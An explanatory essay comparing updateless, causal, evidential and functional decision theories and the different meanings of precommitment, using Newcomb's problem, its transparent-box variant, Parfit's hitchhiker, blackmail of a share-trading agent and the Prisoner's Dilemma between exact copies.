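# Updateless decision theory and precommitment in one-shot games

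## What updateless decision theory says and what precommitment can mean

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for situations in which other agents can predict or duplicate how an agent decides. Under most theories of choice, an agent updates its probabilities on what it has observed and picks the act that now looks best. An agent that follows UDT instead chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account. It then takes the action that this policy prescribes for the observation it has actually made.

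People often summarise updateless decision theory as the advice to act as you would have precommitted to act, because committing in advance is a more familiar idea than maximising over policies. This summary may be wrong, or right only on some readings, because "precommit" can mean several quite different things, and what an agent would have committed to can depend on when it had the chance.

One-shot games, which are played only once, are a good place to test whether an agent benefits from being the sort that sticks to a policy. In a repeated game, an agent has ordinary reasons to keep its word, because the other players will remember what it did and can reward or punish it later. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so any benefit must come from something else, such as a prediction of the agent's choice or another player who reasons exactly as it does.

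### Newcomb's problem and two ways to rate an act

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already guessed which it will be, and has put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. A payoff matrix, the table that shows what each combination of act and circumstance is worth, looks like this:

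| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollars stand for utility, which measures how much the agent values an outcome. In a game between two players, the columns are the other player's acts, and each cell contains two numbers.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the payoffs in its row, weighted by the probability of each column. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the columns to be independent of the acts. It is unclear whether Newcomb's problem meets this condition. The act does not cause the prediction, so in one sense the columns are independent of the acts. But the predictor is reliable, so taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there.

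The two standard theories divide over which sense counts. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by how good the news would be that one had taken it. Write x for what the agent has observed and o for a possible outcome. An agent that follows EDT picks the act a with the highest

EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes and the probability is an ordinary conditional one. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would cause:

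EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o).

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that we set the act to a directly, let its effects change accordingly, and hold everything else fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the case of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. By the EDT formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box and leaves the $1,000 in the other. A CDT agent assigns the same probability p to the opaque box being full whichever act it considers. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the CDT agent takes both and usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor has usually foreseen this and left the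 opaque box empty.

EDT favours one box in this example even if the predictor's accuracy is far below 99%. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the condition: the probability of a two-boxing prediction must be higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing, and the difference must exceed the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here. A predictor who is equally accurate about both kinds of agent therefore has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

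Defenders of CDT know that their agents end up poorer. They point out that two-boxing dominates because the lower cell in each column of the table is better by $1,000. Their usual reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem rewards irrationality. The same entry describes a compromise in which a rational person should prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing itself is irrational when the time comes. Precommitment matters here because the best thing to commit to differs from the best thing to do. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory calls this difference dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given the chance to commit early would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make in the moment.

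A CDT agent can one-box without any commitment if it is unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation run by the predictor. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the million to go into the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the expected advantage of one-boxing, when the agent has equal credence in the two possibilities, as 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This argument works only if the predictor uses a simulation and the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings.

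Offering an agent a commitment can also show how Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, which appears to have the same structure. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does no harm and is worth $1,000 to the agent, while escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, the larger payoff depends on a background fact that the agent's act cannot change, and under a simple version of EDT the agent refrains from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to take one box, effective before the predictor makes her prediction, and another to give up smoking, effective before the cancer spreads. The agent would eagerly accept the first, because it changes the prediction, and refuse the second, because no commitment changes whether the agent has the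 lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the difference to the fact that the predictor reasons about how the agent decides. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. Two choices can be related in the same way, called logical dependence, when both are outputs of the same or an equivalent computation. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, keeps the form of the CDT formula but applies the "do" to the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of to the act. When the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction, because the prediction depends on that output. For the boxes, FDT therefore gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. The lesion doesn't depend on the output, so FDT gives the same answer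 as CDT and the agent smokes.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The formulas for EDT and CDT both contain x, the agent's observation. Both theories are updateful because the agent updates on x before comparing acts. UDT leaves x out of the comparison.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, a program S with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the world that calls S with X receives Y, and any logically equivalent program also returns Y on X. The reader, in choosing an output for S, therefore chooses the output of all these computations at once.

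In Dai's first version the agent optimised its output for each input separately, which turned out to be a flaw, and Dai soon moved to optimising the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. The repaired one goes as follows:

1. List every mapping f from observations to actions. Two possible observations and two actions make four mappings; three observations make eight.
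2. For each f, compute EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summing over every outcome E.
3. Take the mapping f* with the highest EU.
4. On observing X, return f*(X).

An outcome E is a complete history of how the world might run, or of how each of several possible worlds might run if the agent is unsure which one it inhabits. The prior is the set of weights on those worlds. Dai includes the weights in the utility function, which changes the notation but not the sums. The first three steps do not use the observation, so an agent could carry them out once, store f*, and afterwards only look up entries in it.

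Most of the difficulty is in specifying M. M(f, E) is the agent's probability that history E comes about if its program implements f, and for each f these probabilities add up to 1. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" because the consequences of a program having a certain output are partly a mathematical question, and a limited agent cannot always settle such questions by proof. Both Dai and McAllister leave open how M arrives at its probabilities, and McAllister adds that the formalism doesn't even specify how much access M has to the world's source code.

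This gap matters in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor did, so its policies are just the two acts. Suppose M assigns a full box probability 0.99 under one-boxing and 0.01 under two-boxing. Then EU(f) is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. If M assigned the full box the same probability under both policies, the same formula would have the agent take both boxes. Maximising over policies therefore settles Newcomb's problem only once whoever models the problem has put the link between the agent's program and the prediction into M.

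UDT and FDT differ over how to supply M. According to LessWrong, Dai favours conditioning, as EDT does, on probabilities that reflect uncertainty about logic, whereas FDT performs surgery on a graph of dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment. They also say that their preferred form of FDT chooses among policies, as UDT does, so the two theories are closely related. When a problem stipulates how accurate the predictor is, the disagreement over M makes little difference.

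An agent that chooses without updating can still use what it observes, as Dai's urn example shows. An urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a confident wrong prediction greatly lowers its score. A policy here is a table with one stated probability for every possible history of draws.

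Take the entry for the history "one ball so far, red", and call it q. Half of all possible orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red as well. The entry therefore contributes

½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the policy's expected score, and no other entry interferes with it. The expression is highest at q = 4/9. A Bayesian who had conditioned on the first ball would have said 4/9 too. Conditioning divides out the ½, but a constant factor does not move a maximum, so the agent can leave it in. The same reasoning fixes every other entry at the number of red balls remaining over the number of balls remaining.

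In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The stated probabilities were 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 3/6, 2/5, 1/4, and then 0 for the last three draws. The total score was about −7.98, compared with −10 for an agent that said one half every time.

The agent has behaved like a Bayesian without ever setting the probability of a refuted possibility to zero. Dai explains that this works because the agent can safely ignore any world that never gives it input X and does not depend on its output for X. If f(X) makes a difference only in worlds where the agent observes X, the best policy prescribes the same action as updating. The two can differ when f(X) also matters in a world where the agent observes something else, for instance because a predictor there worked out in advance what the agent would do on seeing X.

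### Four things that go by the name of precommitment

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still sail past them. This was a binding commitment, an act that removes or fixes a later choice. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) gives Jon Elster's definition, under which an agent commits herself when her act leaves her with a proper subset of the later options she would otherwise have had, and when binding herself is easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing unaided. Game theorists also count as binding a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from backing out. In a payoff matrix, Elster's kind of commitment deletes a row, while a penalty changes the payoffs in that row. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* adds that a commitment works on a predictor only if the predictor can read it.

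Ulysses is a slightly misleading example of the precommitment discussed here. He has himself tied up because he expects his preferences to change. The agent in Newcomb's problem wants money just as much after the prediction as before, but its act can no longer causally affect the prediction. In other problems, the agent's knowledge changes instead of its preferences.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, models the ability to bind oneself as a set of extra acts, one for each complete strategy, each leading straight to the outcome that strategy would have produced. Adding these acts changes the game. Meacham argues that someone who defends a theory by saying its followers would do well if they could bind themselves has shown only that they would do well in a different situation.

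Rewriting one's own decision procedure is more general than tying oneself to a mast, since the agent does not have to foresee the particular problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT itself recommends that the agent stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. If the predictor made her prediction on Monday and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, the rewrite cannot have caused the prediction, so the new procedure still takes both boxes. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the procedures that CDT and EDT agents would adopt "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT". Son of EDT can also take account of predictions made before the rewrite, because the fact that the agent rewrote itself is evidence about what an earlier predictor foresaw. Neither procedure gives the agent a reason to follow UDT in a problem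 it was "born into", meaning one it already faced before it had any chance to rewrite itself.

Verbeek himself discusses someone who does neither of these things. His Ulysses is a commuter who decides after work to walk past a bar called the Sirens and go home, expecting that at the door he will prefer to go in. On the theory of planning that Verbeek takes from Michael Bratman, the decision makes entering inadmissible, though still possible. Philosophers still dispute whether a bare decision can give anyone a reason in that way. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls a plan rationally choosable if one could rationally settle on it in advance, being sure of following it, and rationally implementable if one could rationally take each step when it comes. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is choosable before the prediction but not implementable. Meacham points out that willpower doesn't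 help such an agent. If a plan agrees with CDT at every step, the agent doesn't need willpower to follow it. If the plan doesn't, an agent that really follows CDT will abandon it.

Hypothetical precommitment doesn't require even a plan. The agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, although it made no commitment and may never have considered the matter before. Meacham constructs such a theory, cohesive decision theory, which evaluates whole strategies using the agent's initial credences and utilities, then prescribes the act that the best strategy specifies. It is very close to UDT and requires neither foresight nor willpower. Meacham also asks which credences count as initial, a question that applies to UDT too. Using the first credences a person happened to have seems arbitrary, and Meacham prefers something like the credences one ought to have with no evidence.

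Writers on UDT use "precommitment" both in the last of these senses and to mean rewriting oneself. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* urges the reader to make one "generalized precommitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This commitment happens at a particular time, and according to CDT it can influence only later predictions. The same post quotes Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 definition of UDT, on which the agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do", with no mention of an actual commitment made at any time.

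### Putting the slogan to the test

Hypothetical precommitment is the sense that fits UDT best, but it doesn't specify when the agent would have bound itself. The timing can matter a great deal for CDT because, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* observes, which policy looks best in advance depends on the earlier standpoint one picks and on how the predictor makes the prediction. So the slogan has to be checked game by game, by asking when the agent could have bound itself, what it would have chosen at that moment by CDT or by EDT, and whether f* prescribes the same.

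Suppose, in ordinary Newcomb's problem, that the predictor makes her prediction at noon and the agent chooses at one o'clock. At eleven, a CDT agent and an EDT agent would both commit to taking one box, since a commitment made then yields the million 99% of the time. At half past twelve, the EDT agent would still do so, but the CDT agent would rather commit to taking both boxes, if offered the chance, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An agent that follows UDT, with the link to the prediction in its M, takes one box regardless of the hour. This is what the CDT agent would commit to at eleven, but not at half past twelve. Meacham describes a version in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. The CDT agent then has no chance to commit before the prediction, but UDT still prescribes one box.

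## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes: binding oneself in time and too late

In ordinary Newcomb's problem, EDT and UDT give the same answer, and neither requires the agent to precommit. Their answers differ in a variant that Gary Drescher published in 2006, in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees the $1,000 in the first box and sees whether the second holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box.

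The words "on seeing it full" keep the problem consistent. If the predictor tried to predict only whether the agent would take one box, an agent could resolve to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, making every prediction wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this by letting the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of its act. Meacham had ruled out such policies by stipulation.

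### What each policy is worth

With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. One-boxing always means taking only the second box, even if it is visibly empty.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
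| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

UDT selects the policy in the top row. An agent that follows it leaves the visible $1,000 behind when the second box is full, and takes the $1,000 in the rare case where the predictor has misjudged it and left the second box empty.

CDT and EDT agents end up with the third policy. An agent that sees a full box is choosing between $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one, and its act can no longer affect whether the million is there. In the ordinary problem, the EDT agent took one box because doing so was good evidence about the contents. Here it has already conditioned on the contents, so its act gives no further evidence about them and it takes both boxes too. *coherent care* calls the outlook behind this the "advice stance", on which a decision problem consists of the agent's present state of mind and the acts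 open to it. How the agent came to see a full box is not part of the problem.

Because the predictor foresees all this, CDT and EDT agents almost always find the second box empty. Given the chance in advance, either would bind itself to the policy in the top row, and it would be worth paying up to $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010 to do so. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold, which Yudkowsky and Soares find alarming. If it can't see the boxes, it is back in the ordinary problem, where it takes only one. A UDT agent needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold. Even if it settles on the policy in the top row only once it is facing the boxes, the predictor will have foreseen this 99% of the time.

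UDT differs from CDT in two ways, and MacDermott and colleagues separate them. An agent can choose a whole policy without updating on what it sees, and it can count logical dependence as well as causation. They define an "updateless CDT" that makes only the first of these changes and rates a policy f by

EU(f) = Σ P(o | do(f)) × U(o),

with no x in the formula. This agent takes one box when it sees the million, because its policy is among the causes of the prediction. An "updateful FDT" agent, which recognises logical dependence but conditions on what it has seen, takes both. So in this problem it is the refusal to update that earns the million. Choosing among policies is not enough by itself, either. An agent that first conditions on the full box and then compares policies will prefer one that takes both boxes.

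### The same choice in the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and pay her. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values survival at $1,000,000.

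Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents keep the money, since paying would neither cause nor indicate anything good. They already know this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990. A policy of keeping the money is worth 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to both gives $990,010 and $11,000, the same figures as for the boxes. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which policy is best, so a UDT agent pays.

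Yudkowsky and Soares wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect the framing affects these choices, since death in the desert is vivid and cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, tries to remove the moral element by replacing the driver with a mean, non-conscious AI. The AI demands only that the agent burn the money, and it destroys itself before the agent reaches the cash machine. The agent's payoffs are unchanged.

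A CDT agent in the desert would like to limit its own options. Carlsmith imagines it strapping on a bomb that will blow off its arm in the city unless it pays. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as paying a penalty to have fewer options, whereas an FDT agent treats its decision process as just as visible to the driver as a public commitment. This bomb changes the payoffs in the city but leaves the choice with the agent. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* uses "binding" more strictly, to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan. A rational agent that bound itself early may therefore end up taking one box, but without deciding to. Whether an unbound agent could rationally do the same is a further dispute, which is sharpest in the case of the bomb in the left box.

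### Two different deadlines

So far the agent could commit before the predictor examined it. Suppose instead that the predictor examines the agent on Monday, the agent hears about the transparent boxes on Tuesday, and it sees them on Wednesday. On Tuesday someone offers to bind the agent to the top-row policy.

As in the ordinary problem, a CDT agent refuses to commit once the prediction has been made. The EDT agent accepts because it has not yet seen the boxes, so it still compares $990,010 for committing with $11,000 for refusing. By Wednesday, when it can see the million, the EDT agent would refuse too. UDT prescribes the same policy on all three days.

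An EDT agent must therefore bind itself before it makes the observation. A blackmail case in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, shows how much this timing can matter. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message. An EDT agent that reads it pays, because paying means there is no scandal.

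An agent with a policy of paying loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average. An agent with a policy of refusing loses only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average, since the scandal is equally likely under either policy. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the message arrived would therefore commit to refusing. CDT and UDT agents refuse without any commitment.

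Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, places the CDT agent's deadline for committing to one-boxing at the point where the predictor gains the information she will use. After that, according to Burgess, two-boxing is rational. If the predictor gathers her data on Monday and thinks about them until Friday, a commitment made on Tuesday is too late to affect her prediction, even though she has not yet made one.

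An early commitment also helps only if the predictor's data can reflect it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* draws Newcomb's problem as a causal diagram with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. This arrow is justified if, for instance, the predictor observes eye movements, body language or neural activity, which the agent's way of deciding could affect. If she knows only the agent's age, sex and education, even an early commitment does not influence her prediction, so a CDT agent has no reason to make one.

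### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

An agent that can rewrite its own program does not have to commit itself one problem at a time. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t will write a program that always chooses what would have been best by a causal calculation made from the standpoint of time t. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, but without the rewrite, the set of things its choices could still cause would change as time passed.

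The result is Son of CDT, which still takes both boxes if the predictor based its prediction on examining the agent before the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that this holds even if the predictor worked out from the original CDT agent what the new program would do. Any further programs that Son of CDT writes will also go by whether a predictor's knowledge is causally downstream of the original rewrite.

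Not everyone accepts that a CDT agent would include this exception for earlier predictions. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at seven o'clock. A skilled predictor who examined it at 6:59 could foresee the rewrite. If the new program takes one box regardless of when the prediction was made, she will have foreseen that and filled the box. The exception therefore seems to cost the agent a million dollars, and it is unclear why an agent that wants money would include it.

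The answer depends on what it means for the program to bring about the money. At seven o'clock, the CDT agent believes that nothing it writes can affect the contents of a box filled by the 6:59 predictor. A program that takes both boxes in that case therefore seems to win $1,000 more than one that takes only the opaque box. Someone who objects that the predictor would have foreseen this exception is letting the prediction vary with the program, and is no longer reasoning causally. I think the defenders of the exception are right about this, given that the agent may write any program.

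The case is less clear if the agent can only choose from a short menu. Suppose it expects to face *a* ordinary Newcomb problems in which the predictor examines it after seven and *b* in which she examined it before, and it can only stay as it is or adopt UDT. By its causal reckoning, adopting UDT gains $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 in each later case and loses $1,000 in each earlier one. It will therefore adopt UDT, even without the exception, unless *b* is more than 979 times *a*. By the same reckoning, a program with the exception is worth $1,000 × *b* more than UDT, so if that program is available, the agent will choose it unless writing the extra clause costs more than that. Part of the disagreement is thus about how to add self-modification to CDT, which doesn't usually include it.

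### Blackmail before and after the theft of the code

The agent judges the exception to be a gain, but it makes the agent vulnerable to anyone who has its old program. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a pair of blackmail problems.

In counterfactual blackmail, a researcher obtains the source code of the share-trading agent and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

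With the virus already in place, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. A policy of refusing would have cost nothing, because the virus would never have appeared. UDT therefore prescribes refusal, even after the agent sees the virus. The researcher's predictions needn't be perfect for refusal to be the better policy. If the researcher misjudged a fraction e of both payers and refusers, and deployed the virus whenever payment seemed likely, refusers would lose $150 million × e on average and payers $100 million × (1 − e), so refusing would be better for any e below 40%.

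A CDT agent that knew someone was about to steal its code would pay to bind itself to refuse. If it bound itself in time, it would get the same result as a UDT agent. An updateless CDT agent also gets this result, by choosing the policy of refusing without any commitment.

Retro blackmail changes the timing. The researcher now holds the agent's original source code, and the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and takes it into account, by working out whether an agent with the original code would use it. Call the rewrite that makes the agent refuse all such demands the patch. The agent's payoffs are:

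| | The researcher's model of the agent applies the patch | The model does not apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| The agent does not apply it | $0 | −$100 million |

A CDT agent compares the cells within each column, because what it does now has no causal effect on a model built from its old code. The patch makes no difference in the left column and costs the agent $50 million in the right. So the agent does not apply the patch, neither does the model, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the agent were certain the model would not apply the patch, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from patching it.

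If an agent follows UDT, it and the model run the same computation on the same question, so either both apply the patch, for $0, or neither does, for −$100 million. The agent therefore applies the patch, although it would have refused the demand anyway.

Committing earlier does not help the CDT agent in retro blackmail. Any rewrite it makes comes after its original code exists, and a blackmailer who works from that code can always predict the rewrite too. Updateless CDT also fails, because a policy adopted now has no causal effect on what a model of the original code does. Refusing to update was enough to handle the transparent boxes and counterfactual blackmail, but handling retro blackmail also requires taking logical dependence into account.

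### Is CDT with precommitment enough?

Many people who first encounter UDT feel that it is unnecessary, because an agent that can rewrite itself can make any commitment it wants, and so could keep CDT and commit early. Dweomite, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tells a story along these lines. Alice and Bob have complete faith in CDT. They hear about Newcomb's problem, agree that it would be wise to precommit to one-boxing just in case, and then decide to precommit for the whole class of such problems. After a lot of mathematics, they arrive at something that looks like UDT or FDT, without ever doubting CDT.

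Another commenter, dxu, replied that Alice and Bob would have arrived at Son of CDT and would still take both boxes whenever the predictor had examined them before their conversation, even if the predictor could foresee its outcome. Vladimir Nesov compared this to a loss of values, saying that a CDT agent behaves as though it did not care about anything its present acts can't cause, and that rewriting itself prevents further loss but does not restore what is already lost.

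*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* contends that humans face practically no such problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. The predictor would have to distinguish a person who was going to make the general commitment from one who was going to adopt FDT, and the two are very similar. This is a good reply for most humans, but it is weaker for a program, because someone may have kept its original code.

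Defenders of CDT can also accept the losses. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce hold that it can be rational to want to bind oneself to one act and later to prefer another. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could really set up, where predictions are only just good enough for EDT to favour one box, and argues that taking both is rational in them. If that is right, an agent that missed its deadline for binding itself has made no mistake. But then the defence of CDT rests on the claim that two-boxing is rational, and the option to precommit adds nothing to it. Meacham's objection also applies: an agent that could have done well by binding itself is in a different situation from one that never had the chance.

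The wish to rewrite oneself may show less than it seems to. Carlsmith notes that if a powerful being paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, even though it would still be false. In Schwarz's more pointed example, Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but a demon has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but an agent committed to one-boxing in the original problem gets $1,000, while one committed to two-boxing gets $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either problem is more likely, so an agent that doesn't know which it will face has no clear reason to bind itself in advance.

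A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, and seldom act like the demon. This objection concerns how likely each problem is, and UDT's answer depends on that too. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability r to facing the original problem and 1 − r to facing Newcomb's Revenge, with perfect predictors in both. A policy of one-boxing in the original is worth r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000, while a policy of two-boxing there is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. One-boxing is better only if r is above about 50.03%. An agent with a lower r that follows UDT would take both boxes in the original problem, even after learning that it faced that problem, because its policy there would also have determined what the demon put in the box in Newcomb's Revenge.

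## The Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies

An agent that chose its policy without updating lost in retro blackmail because nothing it did could causally affect a model built from its old code. The Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies raises the same difficulty without a threat or anything to observe before choosing.

*The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) traces the game to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, who discovered it in 1950. Albert Tucker named it after a story about two prisoners who can each inform on the other. Each player either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

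| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the twin game, both players are deterministic programs with the same source code and the same input, and both know this. Each cares only about its own payoff. MacDermott and colleagues add that a player does not know its own move at the start, because it can find out what its code will do only by deciding.

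### One table, two comparisons

Suppose the agent thinks its twin will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q, and defecting is worth 3 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Soares and Fallenstein use these sums to explain why a CDT agent defects. Its move has no causal effect on its twin's, so it uses the same q whether it cooperates or defects, and defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is. The argument also works without probabilities because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The twin reasons in the same way, so two CDT agents both defect and get 1 each.

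A UDT agent has nothing to observe, so its only policies are the two moves. If its program returns "cooperate", so does its twin's, and M gives probability 1 to the top-left cell. If its program returns "defect", M gives probability 1 to the bottom-right cell. The agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The payoffs of 3 and 0 don't affect its choice, because the copies cannot make different moves.

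The UDT agent could use the CDT agent's formulas and still cooperate. It would put q = 1 into 2q when considering cooperation, and q = 0 into 2q + 1 when considering defection. The CDT agent differs only in that it keeps q the same for both moves. An EDT agent also lets q vary, because its own cooperation would be conclusive evidence that its twin cooperates, so it cooperates too.

The same disagreement arose over Newcomb's problem, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two problems differ only in inessential details. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other does not take their $1,000. The matrix above has the same structure with smaller numbers, since a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. The twin takes the place of the predictor. Lewis notes that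 a prediction need not come in advance, as long as the agent's choice has no effect on it. One way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of that person in a replica of their situation and watch.

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent could justify taking one box if it thought it might be the predictor's simulation and cared about the real agent's winnings. The same argument doesn't justify cooperating here, because each copy cares only about its own payoff, and defecting causes it to get 1 more whichever copy it is.

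### The largest entry on the diagonal

The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same moves and swapping the players only swaps their payoffs. If the rows and columns list the moves in the same order, the outcomes where both players make the same move lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Two copies that do not randomise always land on this diagonal and get equal payoffs. In any symmetric game between such copies, a UDT agent therefore chooses the move with the largest payoff on the diagonal. Randomising can help in some other games, but not in this one. If each copy independently cooperated with probability p, its expected payoff would be 1 + p, which is highest when p = 1.

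Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, states the rule formally and calls the result a Hofstadter equilibrium. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so raising a lone defector's payoff from 3 to 3,000 would not change the result. *Superrational types* (2018) proves that every symmetric game has at least one such equilibrium. It also explains that the rule needs symmetry because in other games, moves with the same name can have very different consequences for the two players. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) excludes games in which two entries tie for the largest, because the rule then gives no unique answer. A tie is harmless for exact copies because they use the same method to break it.

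Although the rule ignores every payoff off the diagonal, Fourny shows that it meets two conditions that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed for players who think the other's move may depend on their own. The first is that players repeatedly delete any move whose best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other move. The second is that each player gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself. The rule meets this second condition because if some move guarantees at least g, its entry on the diagonal is at least g, and so the largest diagonal entry is also at least g. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, and the copies each get 2.

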